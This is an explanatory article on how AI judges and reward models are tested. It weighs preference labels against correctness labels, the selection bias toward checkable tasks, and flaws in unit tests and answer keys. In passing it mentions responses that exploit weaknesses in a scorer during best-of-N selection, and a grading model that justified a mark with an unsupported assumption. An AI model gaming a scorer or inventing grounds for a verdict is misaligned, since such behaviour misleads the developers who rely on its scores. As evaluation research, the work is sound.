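# Testing AI judges on tasks with checkable answers: selection bias and transfer to open-ended work

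## AI judges, how they are tested, and the argument about selection

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores, grades or compares the outputs of other models. A developer puts the material to be evaluated into a prompt together with instructions for evaluating it, and the model's reply serves as the verdict. The literature usually calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", LLM being short for large language model. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

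$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here x is the item being evaluated and C is its context, usually a prompt template and sometimes the earlier conversation. The sign ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the model, and E is its output, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two responses and either names the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two models were asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B produced three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B produced a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, picked Vicuna-13B's response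 and wrote that it was accurate and more detailed, while LLaMA-13B's was repetitive.

In single-response grading, the judge marks one response at a time. For example, one of the questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and the judge gives a single post a mark out of ten. This needs fewer judgments than comparing pairs when there are many models to rank, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But a single mark can miss a small difference between two good responses, and marks are likely to shift if the developer changes the judge. In either format, the prompt may also include a reference answer or a rubric (a list of separate criteria for grading the response).

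A reward model also judges responses, but it outputs a number instead of text. Developers make one by modifying a language model to produce a score and training it further on pairs of responses for which people have marked the one they prefer. The model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. It gets its criteria from its training data, whereas a prompted judge gets them from the prompt. The two categories can overlap. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench*, a test that pairs right responses with wrong ones, that developers can also train models on a judge's preferences, which makes the judge a kind of reward model.

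Tan and colleagues list three jobs for AI judges. One is scoring benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. On MT-bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, GPT-4 grades 160 responses from each model, and the average grade is the model's score.

Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, the judge scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A judge's errors can therefore distort what the model learns, as well as how models are ranked.

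Judges and reward models are also used for best-of-N selection, in which a developer draws N responses from a model and keeps the one scored highest. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures success as the expected true score of the selected response. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard use of reward models.) A larger N makes the pool more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that happens to exploit a weakness in the scorer.

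### Human votes as the yardstick

To test a judge, researchers need cases for which they already know the correct verdict. At first they used preference labels, which record which response a person liked better. The first systematic study of AI judges, by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, relied on these labels. The team wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, and generated answers with six models. They then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer.

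Agreement here is the probability that a randomly chosen judge of one type and a randomly chosen judge of another give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions of MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time in pairwise comparison, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This human agreement level is the natural standard for assessing GPT-4's figure, because a judge cannot agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves.

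Both figures leave out ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. If those cases are counted as ties and ties are included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and this became the standard argument for using AI judges.

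*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) still describes agreement with human judgments as a central requirement. For reward models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) names ranking accuracy as the primary metric, meaning the share of cases in which the model scores the preferred response highest. A main reason it is popular is that researchers can compute it from preference labels alone, without knowing the true quality of a response.

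Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, doubt that human judgments have been validated well enough to test AI judges against. In measurement theory, agreement with people is evidence of "convergent validity", meaning that a new measure tracks an older one that researchers have already validated. But studies of generated text define criteria such as fluency differently or not at all, give annotators vague instructions and use different scales, so it is unclear what a judge's agreement with the annotators shows.

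In the MT-bench study, when a person's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed that person the verdict and its explanation. People found the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. They may have voted carelessly the first time, or they may have given up a sound opinion because the explanation was fluent, and collecting more votes would not settle which.

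### Right answers as the yardstick

Tan and colleagues make a narrower complaint about difficult tasks. Testing judges on human preferences assumes that crowd raters are objective and make no mistakes. That may hold for simple questions, but it is much less plausible when a rater has a few minutes to find the bug in a program or the gap in a mathematical proof. Raters who cannot follow the substance may favour the response that sounds more plausible or is longer.

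In the Federal Reserve example, Vicuna's winning response claimed that mortgage rates may go up when the Fed buys bonds. According to standard economics, buying bonds raises their price, which lowers their yield and tends to pull other interest rates down. GPT-4 nonetheless described the response as accurate, and a human voter who didn't know the economics would probably have missed the error too. Vicuna's response was still the better of the two, so a vote for it would have been a good preference label, even though it would have left the mistake undetected.

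Researchers have therefore turned to correctness labels, which mark one response as right and another as wrong based on an answer key or an automatic check rather than anyone's taste. An automatic check is a program that tests whether a response is right. It may compare the final answer with a stored one, run code against unit tests (small trials with known results), or pass a proof to a proof checker. A task with such a check or an agreed answer key is a checkable task, which many papers call "verifiable". An open-ended task, such as giving advice or writing an essay or research report, has many acceptable responses and no answer key.

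The test itself is simple. Researchers take a checkable question, collect several responses, run the check, and pair a response that passed with one that failed. They show the pair to the judge without the key and ask which is better. If $a_i$ is the label on pair i and $v_i$ the judge's verdict, then over N pairs

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_i = a_i]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Coin-flipping scores 50%. Withholding the key matters, because judges sometimes work with one. *CompassVerifier* (2025) uses the term "objective judgment" for the easier job of comparing a response with a known answer, and "subjective judgment" for scoring or comparing responses when there is no known answer.

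Frick and colleagues, who test reward models against both kinds of label, value correctness labels because the style of a response does not influence them. They explicitly assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Tan and colleagues make a similar assumption when they rank what a judge should look for. A judge should first check whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and use style only to choose between responses that pass both checks. For example, if the instruction asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but does not attempt the question, and "Madrid" should beat both, whatever its style.

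On open-ended tasks, this ranking often does not settle which response is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two correct responses, one rich in detail and the other short and direct. Different users will want different ones, and no fact makes either group wrong. The paper adds that disagreement alone does not show that a question has no single right answer, since people also disagree about things that evidence could settle. But where there is no single right verdict, a judge's choice cannot be labelled correct or incorrect.

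### The argument

Correctness labels are therefore available for some tasks and not others, and the tasks without them include much of what people want judges for. That is the start of an argument against reading too much into the tests:

1. Tests that use correctness labels cluster in checkable tasks, chiefly mathematics, code and short factual questions.
2. Automatic checks already exist for those tasks, so they are the ones where developers least need an AI judge.
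3. A judge's accuracy may differ between one kind of task and another.
4. So high accuracy on these tests is weak evidence about the work for which developers do rely on judges.

The argument is that tests of AI judges have a selection bias. Tasks are chosen for the tests because they are easy to label, and being easy to label may also affect how well judges do on them. No single author has put the argument in this form. It combines remarks from several works, most of them written to make some other point.

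Tests of AI judges cluster around tasks with checkable answers because of how the tests are built. Tan and colleagues' procedure needs questions with known answers and an algorithm for checking responses, so researchers who use it choose subjects that have both. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduces a dataset of creative writing, objects that the infrastructure for evaluation "remains anchored in verifiable metrics" while writing makes up over 40% of people's interactions with language models.

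The claim that AI judges are needed comes mostly from work on training. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reinforcement learning with automatic checks often focuses on mathematics and coding because a program can verify the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) says that open-ended domains such as medicine lack such checks, and that the usual substitute is an AI judge that scores each response against a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that programs cannot check the "vast majority" of real-world tasks. On this account, AI judges are used on tasks that lack both automatic checks and correctness labels.

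The most modest premise is that a judge's accuracy may vary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, argue that a single accuracy figure does not show the conditions under which a judge succeeds or fails, and that two judges with similar figures may fail for very different reasons. Chehbouni and colleagues hold that researchers have to assess a judge's validity in the context of its use. *LLJ Cards* (2026) explains that validity requires scores that can be meaningfully interpreted in relation to the concept they are supposed to measure. "Contains the right answer" and "is good advice" are different concepts, so a score may be valid for one and not the other.

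The argument depends heavily on the claim about need. If developers used judges mainly to grade mathematics and code, the tests would sample the work that matters and there would be no gap. The ranking proposed by Tan and colleagues, which puts correctness before style, also partly answers the argument. If that ranking is right, a judge that cannot tell right from wrong is a poor judge of anything with facts in it, including most advice and every research report. A low score on checkable tasks should therefore worry people who use judges elsewhere. But the argument is about high scores, and it does not follow that a high score should reassure them.

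The argument about selection has a weak conclusion and a strong one, which are easy to confuse. Both concern transfer, which is when a result about a judge on the tasks researchers tested also holds on other tasks. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of mathematics pairs and a company wants to use it to grade medical advice. The weak conclusion is that transfer is unproven. The judge may be excellent or very poor at grading advice, and the company cannot tell which from the 90% score. The strong conclusion is that transfer fails, meaning that either the judge is markedly worse at grading advice or the judges that do best on mathematics are not the best on advice.

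The four steps support the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because step 3 establishes only that accuracy *may* differ. Reasoning about where labels come from cannot show that it does. Someone who accepts the weak conclusion should test the judge on advice before relying on it, while someone who accepts the strong one should stop choosing judges by their mathematics scores.

To establish the strong conclusion, researchers would have to run the same judges on both kinds of task. For the open-ended tasks they would usually have to rely on preference labels, where raw percentages can be misleading. If human raters agree with one another 81% of the time about which advice is better, a judge that agrees with them 80% of the time does about as well as another person would, even if it scored 90% on mathematics.

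## How correctness labels are made and which tasks they reach

Tests with correctness labels cluster in mathematics, code and short factual questions, largely because of how researchers make the labels. JudgeBench, from 2024, is a useful example because Tan and colleagues described their method as a general procedure that others can apply to new datasets.

### From exam question to labelled pair

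Tan and colleagues start with a difficult dataset and have one strong model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write several responses to each question. They grade the responses against the answer key and drop any question whose responses are all right or all wrong. They make pairs of one right and one wrong response from the remaining questions, and show each pair to the judge twice, once in each order.

One of the questions comes from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines. The question asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right, and offers ten options. The answer is option I, the left lateral pterygoid. To make grading easy, the prompt tells the model to end its response with its chosen letter written five times in a row, and a program searches for that string.

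Suppose GPT-4o answers this question five times, and three responses end in IIIII while two end in GGGGG, the left temporalis. Because the outcomes are mixed, the researchers keep the question and pair an I response with a G response. Both go through the anatomy step by step in the same style. To choose well, the judge has to know or work out which muscle is the right answer.

The judge earns the point if it picks the right response in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. Declaring two ties counts as wrong, as does picking a different response in each order. Under this rule, a judge that always prefers the response it sees first scores zero, and one that makes a new random guess each time scores about 25%. The order cannot change a reward model's verdict, so a reward model that guesses scores 50%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the baseline throughout. That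 baseline is appropriate for reward models, but it makes prompted judges look closer to guessing than they are.

The original 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o scored 51% when the prompt only asked for the better response, and 57% when a longer prompt told it to write its own answer first. With the longer prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before replying, scored 75%. The best reward model scored 64%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

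Several models trained specifically as judges did much worse. PandaLM scored 13%, largely because it declared a tie 479 of the 700 times it was shown a pair. It could also take in so little text that the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of long responses. JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of the pairs. These low scores reflect frequent ties and sensitivity to the order of the responses, as well as trouble telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

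Scores for individual subjects are imprecise because some subjects have few pairs. Coding has 42, so a judge with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score anywhere from 45% to 75%. Results on the knowledge questions are more reliable. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of knowledge pairs from 154 to 770, the ranking of the six judges they tested stayed the same.

### Which subjects and which pairs get in

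Correctness labels require an answer key, which limits the subjects a benchmark can cover. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from knowledge questions in MMLU-Pro, logic puzzles and competition mathematics in LiveBench, and programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Researchers can apply the same method to any dataset with an answer key, but adding such datasets does not extend it to tasks without checkable answers.

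Most of these datasets also began as benchmarks for models that answer questions. A test for judges built on them has the same subjects and style of question, whether or not those resemble what people ask a judge to grade.

A second selection within each subject keeps only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Tan and colleagues sampled 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 from each discipline, and only 347 of them, about a quarter, met this condition. They then drew 11 pairs from each discipline, for a total of 154. LiveCodeBench had more than 300 problems and yielded 42 pairs. A JudgeBench score therefore measures how well a judge does on questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently.

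Tan and colleagues select pairs this way because they expect a model that cannot answer a question consistently to also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones, which should make the surviving pairs hard. They also take both responses in a pair from the same model. If the responses came from different models, the judge might favour text from its own model, or spot the weaker writer without checking the answer. In JudgeBench the right and wrong responses have almost the same average length, 562 and 561 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so preferring longer responses does not help a judge.

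The drawback is that the pairs concentrate on one model's weak spots. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o's responses | Accuracy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Someone choosing between these two judges would have picked Claude based on the original pairs and GPT-4o based on the new ones, although both sets came from the same datasets by the same method. The gaps between other judges were similar on both sets, so the distortion seems to affect mainly the model that wrote the responses. Even so, changing how researchers chose the pairs was enough to reverse a ranking while the subject matter stayed the same.

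JudgeBench compares responses from a single model, as judges do in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. It matches less closely the job of ranking different models for a benchmark, where responses differ in style and length, because JudgeBench removes those differences on purpose.

A program that checks responses against an answer key can still mislabel them. In one response to the jaw question, GPT-4o chose the correct muscle but ended with IIIIi, the last letter in lower case, so the program found no match and marked the response wrong. If that response had gone into a pair, the judge would have seen two responses naming the same muscle, one labelled wrong only because of a typo. To catch such errors on the exam questions and puzzles, the researchers also had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, grade each response using the correct answer. They discarded any response on which the program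 and the model disagreed. The two agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 responses to the MMLU-Pro questions, so this filter removed few of them.

The answer key also covers only the final answer. A response can reach the right letter by luck or bad reasoning and still count as right, and a judge that marks it down for the reasoning is then scored as wrong. Frick and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their own test, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They sampled 32 responses to each question from a single model and, with some exceptions, dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. The lower limit is meant to exclude questions that a model gets right only by guessing. But blind guessing on a four-option question is right about 25% of the time, well above the limit, so some lucky answers probably remain.

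The need for varied outcomes can also affect how responses are written. Frick and colleagues found that some models produced almost the same program every time on a set of short Python tasks. The researchers changed the prompt to ask for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the responses longer and more varied.

### What the tests contain

Other correctness-labelled tests use different mixtures of tasks. Frick and colleagues drew on five existing benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) focused on coding in *CodeJudgeBench*, partly because newer models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close to a perfect score on JudgeBench. They started from 1,055 contest problems. The judge compares two programs, two attempts to repair a faulty program, or two test cases, where it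 must decide which one gives the correct output for its input. The labels come from unit tests or known outputs, and this team also discarded problems that didn't have both right and wrong responses.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to cover a wider range of skills. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on these.

| Test | Size | Tasks | Share in mathematics and code |
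|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (Tan and colleagues) | 350 pairs | 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics, 42 coding | 28% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness part (Frick and colleagues) | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | About 510 each from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP Plus (code) and IFEval (instructions) | About 40% |
| CodeJudgeBench (Jiang and colleagues) | 5,352 pairs | 2,103 writing code, 2,409 repairing code, 840 writing unit tests | 100% |
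| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | 1,865 prompts | 475 factuality, 160 precise instructions, 183 mathematics, 450 safety, 495 focus, 102 ties | 10% |

Mathematics and code are a minority in three of the four tests. In JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations, most of the other items are exam questions and logic puzzles with short answers. The first step of the argument fits these two tests well as long as it includes "short factual questions" and not just mathematics and code.

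The four tests are also not fully independent, because some draw questions from the same sources. JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations both use MMLU-Pro, and JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench both take their programming problems from LiveCodeBench. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench, another test from 2024, reuses the prompts of the original RewardBench and varies the style and length of the responses to see whether these sway a reward model.

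### How RewardBench 2 reaches further

RewardBench 2 is the main counterexample to the first step, because it applies correctness labels to more than exam-style questions. Nine-tenths of its prompts fall outside mathematics, and it has no separate domain for code. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished and come from real conversations between people and chatbots. The overall score is an unweighted average of six domain scores, so mathematics counts for only a sixth of it. But Malik and colleagues had to make the labels differently in each domain, and the methods vary considerably in how certain they are and in what they test.

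Mathematics answers can be checked in principle, but how easy they are to label depends partly on how someone asks the question. The prompts came from users and had no answer keys, so the team drew five responses from each of several models and took the most common answer as correct. Matching the other responses to that answer was difficult because users' questions allow different units, rounding and wordings. A language model did the matching, but it made mistakes, so the researchers checked every item by hand. In one item, the user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response describes it as acute and scalene, while the incorrect ones describe it as obtuse, in some cases after stating that 80° is more than 90°.

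For precise instructions, Malik and colleagues add a rule to a user's question and have a program check whether each response obeys it. One prompt asks for the root meaning of the word "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The program can check for the emoji but can't judge the quality of the explanation. Malik and colleagues say it is unclear whether a poor response that obeys the rule is better than a good one that breaks it. They avoid the question by taking all four responses from the same model, so that quality should be similar, and by removing rules so strict that obeying them spoils the writing. The task is fairly open-ended, but the label covers only whether the response obeys the rule.

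The factuality domain is closer to the work people want judges for. One prompt asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. A good answer runs to several paragraphs, and many different answers would be acceptable. One wrong response mentions a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six in Test cricket. To do well, a judge has to find the false statement in a long, mostly sensible text, much as anyone grading a research report does.

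No program can label such responses, so Malik and colleagues used two language models. GPT-4o first sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate. They then grouped the responses into sets of one accurate and three inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each set. They discarded every item on which the two models disagreed, about 30%, and spot-checked the results.

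A factuality score therefore measures how often a judge agrees with two other AI judges. If both accept the same false claim, a judge that correctly rejects it loses a point. The discarded 30% probably includes many of the hardest cases, which would make the remaining items easier than the domain as a whole. The errors may also be easier to spot, because more than half of the material includes responses from models that the researchers had told to make subtle mistakes, and reward models had more trouble with unprompted mistakes.

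The published scores give another reason for caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had agreed with the label on every item in this domain, yet it scored only 73% when the researchers later tested it as a judge. Part of the gap may come from the marking. The researchers tried two prompts for each model, one asking for the best of the four responses and one asking for a separate mark for each, and reported the higher score. Models often give several responses the same mark, which earns only partial credit. Even so, the gap suggests that the label depends on how one asks the model as well as on the facts. Unit tests do not have this problem, since a program that passes them once will normally pass them again.

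The safety labels depend on a policy about what a model should do. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The response labelled right refuses and mentions the risk of infection, while the three labelled wrong give instructions. Another developer might prefer a response that explains the risks and then helps, and no fact about tattoo guns would settle the disagreement. GPT-4o applied written rubrics to the responses, and the researchers checked every item by hand. They also excluded types of request on which opinion is unsettled, including subjective matters and questions that lack necessary details. This makes the labels easier to defend, but it removes some of the requests that most resemble open-ended work.

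### Off-topic answers and lists of right answers

Focus, the largest domain, contains general requests such as writing tasks and broad questions. The researchers create the wrong responses by changing the prompt. In one example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. A language model rewrites this into slightly different questions, which other models answer. The judge sees the original question with one response that addresses it and three that discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment or American public opinion.

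The label is fairly reliable, since a response to another question is normally worse than a response to the one asked, though the researchers checked the method rather than every item. But a judge can get full marks on this item by detecting that three responses are off topic, even if it can't assess whether the on-topic response describes the history correctly or weighs the arguments fairly. The reward model with the highest overall score in the published results got 98% of the focus items right.

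Frick and colleagues had already objected in 2024 to tests that create wrong responses by altering prompts. They argued that such errors are forced and do not represent the responses a reward model scores when it is used in training. The focus items are open to this objection, because a model answering the atomic bomb question is more likely to write a shallow or one-sided response than to answer a different question. The method still tests something useful, since a judge that rewards fluent but irrelevant text would judge almost any task poorly.

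The ties domain deals with questions that have several right answers. For example, a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, and red and green are equally good. The scoring checks whether a reward model gives every right answer a higher score than every wrong one. It also checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If $R$ is the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $r$ the score that the reward model gives, the two conditions are

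$$\min_{a \in R} r(a) > \max_{b \in W} r(b)$$

$$\min_{a \in R} r(a) - \max_{b \in W} r(b) > \max_{a \in R} r(a) - \min_{a \in R} r(a)$$

Suppose the model scores the two right answers, red and green, at 8 and 7, and the wrong answer, brown, at 3. Green beats brown by 4 and the right answers differ by only 1, so the model meets both conditions. If red scored 12 instead, the model would meet the first condition but fail the second, because the gap between red and green would be 5, larger than the gap between green and brown.

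Like this domain, open-ended tasks have many acceptable responses, which a pair of one right and one wrong answer doesn't capture. But the colours of the rainbow are a short list that anyone can write in advance, while nobody can list every acceptable essay about the atomic bomb, and some of those essays are better than others.

### Certainty against reach

Malik and colleagues get correctness labels for everyday requests in two main ways. For factuality and safety, they accept labels that are less certain because they rest on models' opinions or on a policy. For precise instructions and focus, the labels are more certain but cover a narrower question, such as whether the response includes the requested emoji or stays on topic. JudgeBench avoids both compromises because its questions come with answer keys, but it covers only the kinds of task for which someone has written a key.

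Two responses to the atomic bomb question could both be accurate, on topic and properly formatted, even though one weighs the arguments and the other only lists them. None of these methods would distinguish the two, so the comparison would need a preference label. Someone using a judge to improve a model's essays would ordinarily need to make comparisons like this.

The first step of the argument therefore needs rewording. Correctness labels can reach almost any subject, including cricket and the history of the Second World War, but they cover only properties of a response that someone can define as right or wrong beforehand. Such properties often account for most of what a user wants from mathematics or code, because a program that fails its tests is of little use however well it reads. They account for only part of what a user wants from an essay or advice.

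This affects which test is the better guide for a particular job. Someone who needs a judge for research reports could look at JudgeBench, which has very reliable labels, but its task is choosing between answers to an exam question. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 is closer to the job because the judge has to find errors in long answers, but some of its labels may be wrong. Expert checking would make those labels more reliable, but it would be a lot of work. Malik and colleagues checked all 183 mathematics items by hand, and doing the same for factuality would mean checking every claim in about 1,900 responses.

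## Where judges are needed and where an automatic check will do

The second step of the argument is that developers have the least need for an AI judge on tasks that already have automatic checks. "Need" here means what a competent judge would add to the checks available for a task. Suppose a developer has to accept or reject a set of responses. If the checks alone lead to the right decision in a share $A_c$ of cases, and the checks plus a competent judge do so in a share $A_{c+j}$, then

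$$\text{need} = A_{c+j} - A_c \leq 1 - A_c$$

If the checks already get 98% of decisions right, a judge can improve accuracy by at most two percentage points. The definition of need assumes a competent judge, because a poor one adds nothing even where the need is great. Need also depends on the decision. Tests may be enough to decide whether a program works, but not whether a company should build on it.

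An arithmetic problem such as 17 × 24 doesn't need a judge, because a program can compare the response with 408. There is still some need for a judge when code comes with unit tests, because it might notice a bug that no test triggers or code that nobody else could maintain.

Even in mathematics, answer matching is little help with a long proof written in prose. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counts a solution as correct only if it is logically sound and reaches the right final answer. An answer key can check only the final answer, and a task that asks for a proof of a given statement doesn't have one.

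AI judges also struggle to follow arguments. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that defined a graph wrongly and then applied Hall's theorem to it. The theorem gives the condition for matching everyone in one group with a partner from another. The grading system produced justifications for several different grades. One gave the proof a 0 because the theorem, though valid, was applied to the wrong graph. Another gave it a 6 by assuming, without evidence, that the student had corrected the definition midway. With an ordinary prompt, the model added up marks for separate steps without accounting for the effect of the first mistake. It gave similar marks on repeated attempts, so a majority vote would not have helped.

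Automatic checks can verify very little of what makes medical advice good. If a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, a program can confirm that the reply is short or includes an emergency number, but a judge still has to decide whether the advice is sound and suits the child.

### New questions have no answer key

A benchmark has an answer key because someone wrote one in advance. A person who asks a chatbot a new mathematics question usually doesn't know the answer, and neither does the developer. If the developer draws 16 responses for best-of-N selection, they have no key to check them against, even if the question resembles those in JudgeBench.

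A judge can grade a solution without an answer key. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, includes a grading prompt that lists only the problem, the solution and any additional materials as inputs. The prompt has a council of graders challenge the solution line by line, a defender argue that the apparent gaps are fixable slips, and a chief grader decide.

This objection weakens the second step most, because for at least one real job, accuracy on checkable questions is close to what the developer wants to know. But it doesn't apply to every new question, because some answers are easy to confirm without a key. Factoring 8,633 takes some work, but multiplying 89 by 97 confirms the answer immediately. A programmer may already have tests. The developer can also take the most common answer among the 16, as Malik and colleagues did to label users' mathematics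 questions. A judge is needed only for what it adds to these simpler methods.

### Automatic checks make mistakes

The second step also assumes that the checks are right. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four set-ups for matching answers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another was too lenient with large numbers because it allowed an error of one part in 10,000. It accepted 10,001, for example, when the right answer was 10,000.

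These figures are not error rates on real responses, because models produce some of the rewritten forms more often than others. Most of the errors are better fixed by improving the program than by using a judge.

The answer key for an automatic check can be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

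For code, much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change resolves the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

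In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of one specific solution. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description, as in one task where the tests cover three bugs and only one is described.

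The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that the model found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks in that set. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

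In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*) looked for overly strict tests in both benchmarks. They gave two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They flagged a task only if both judges thought some such solutions would fail. Among tasks whose status was known, the two judges together flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. Across the benchmarks, they flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

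Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests also let more bad patches through. When Claude had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. When Claude could decline to loosen a test and didn't see the judges' comments, 49% passed on flagged tasks and none on the others. Claude was also one of the two judges, so this last result partly repeats its earlier verdict. Even so, overly strict tests seem to reject many working patches.

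Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 best submissions.

So judges can help even where unit tests exist, without having to grade every patch. Aggarwal and Hu used their judges to inspect the tests, which takes two verdicts per task. Once someone has repaired a test, it can grade any number of patches without a judge.

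### What a pass leaves open

Even a correct test may not measure what the developer wants to know. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They decided whether they would merge each one (add it to the project).

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the results so that 68% counted as full marks. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

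Some of these patches broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, which better tests might have caught. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback, so newer models may do better. But a developer who had merged every passing patch would have been wrong about half the time, so a human or AI reviewer could still add a lot.

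Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example of what tests miss. FrontierCode is a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, and one of its tasks is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The text on the screen is the same either way, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the first line could end up in a different place from the rest. The maintainer who wrote the criteria would refuse to merge the patch for this reason.

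A right answer can also rest on wrong reasoning, as can happen in JudgeBench, and this matters for some purposes. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes students who work out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front. They get −3, which is correct, but the same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. A tutor needs to know about this misunderstanding even when the student's answer is right.

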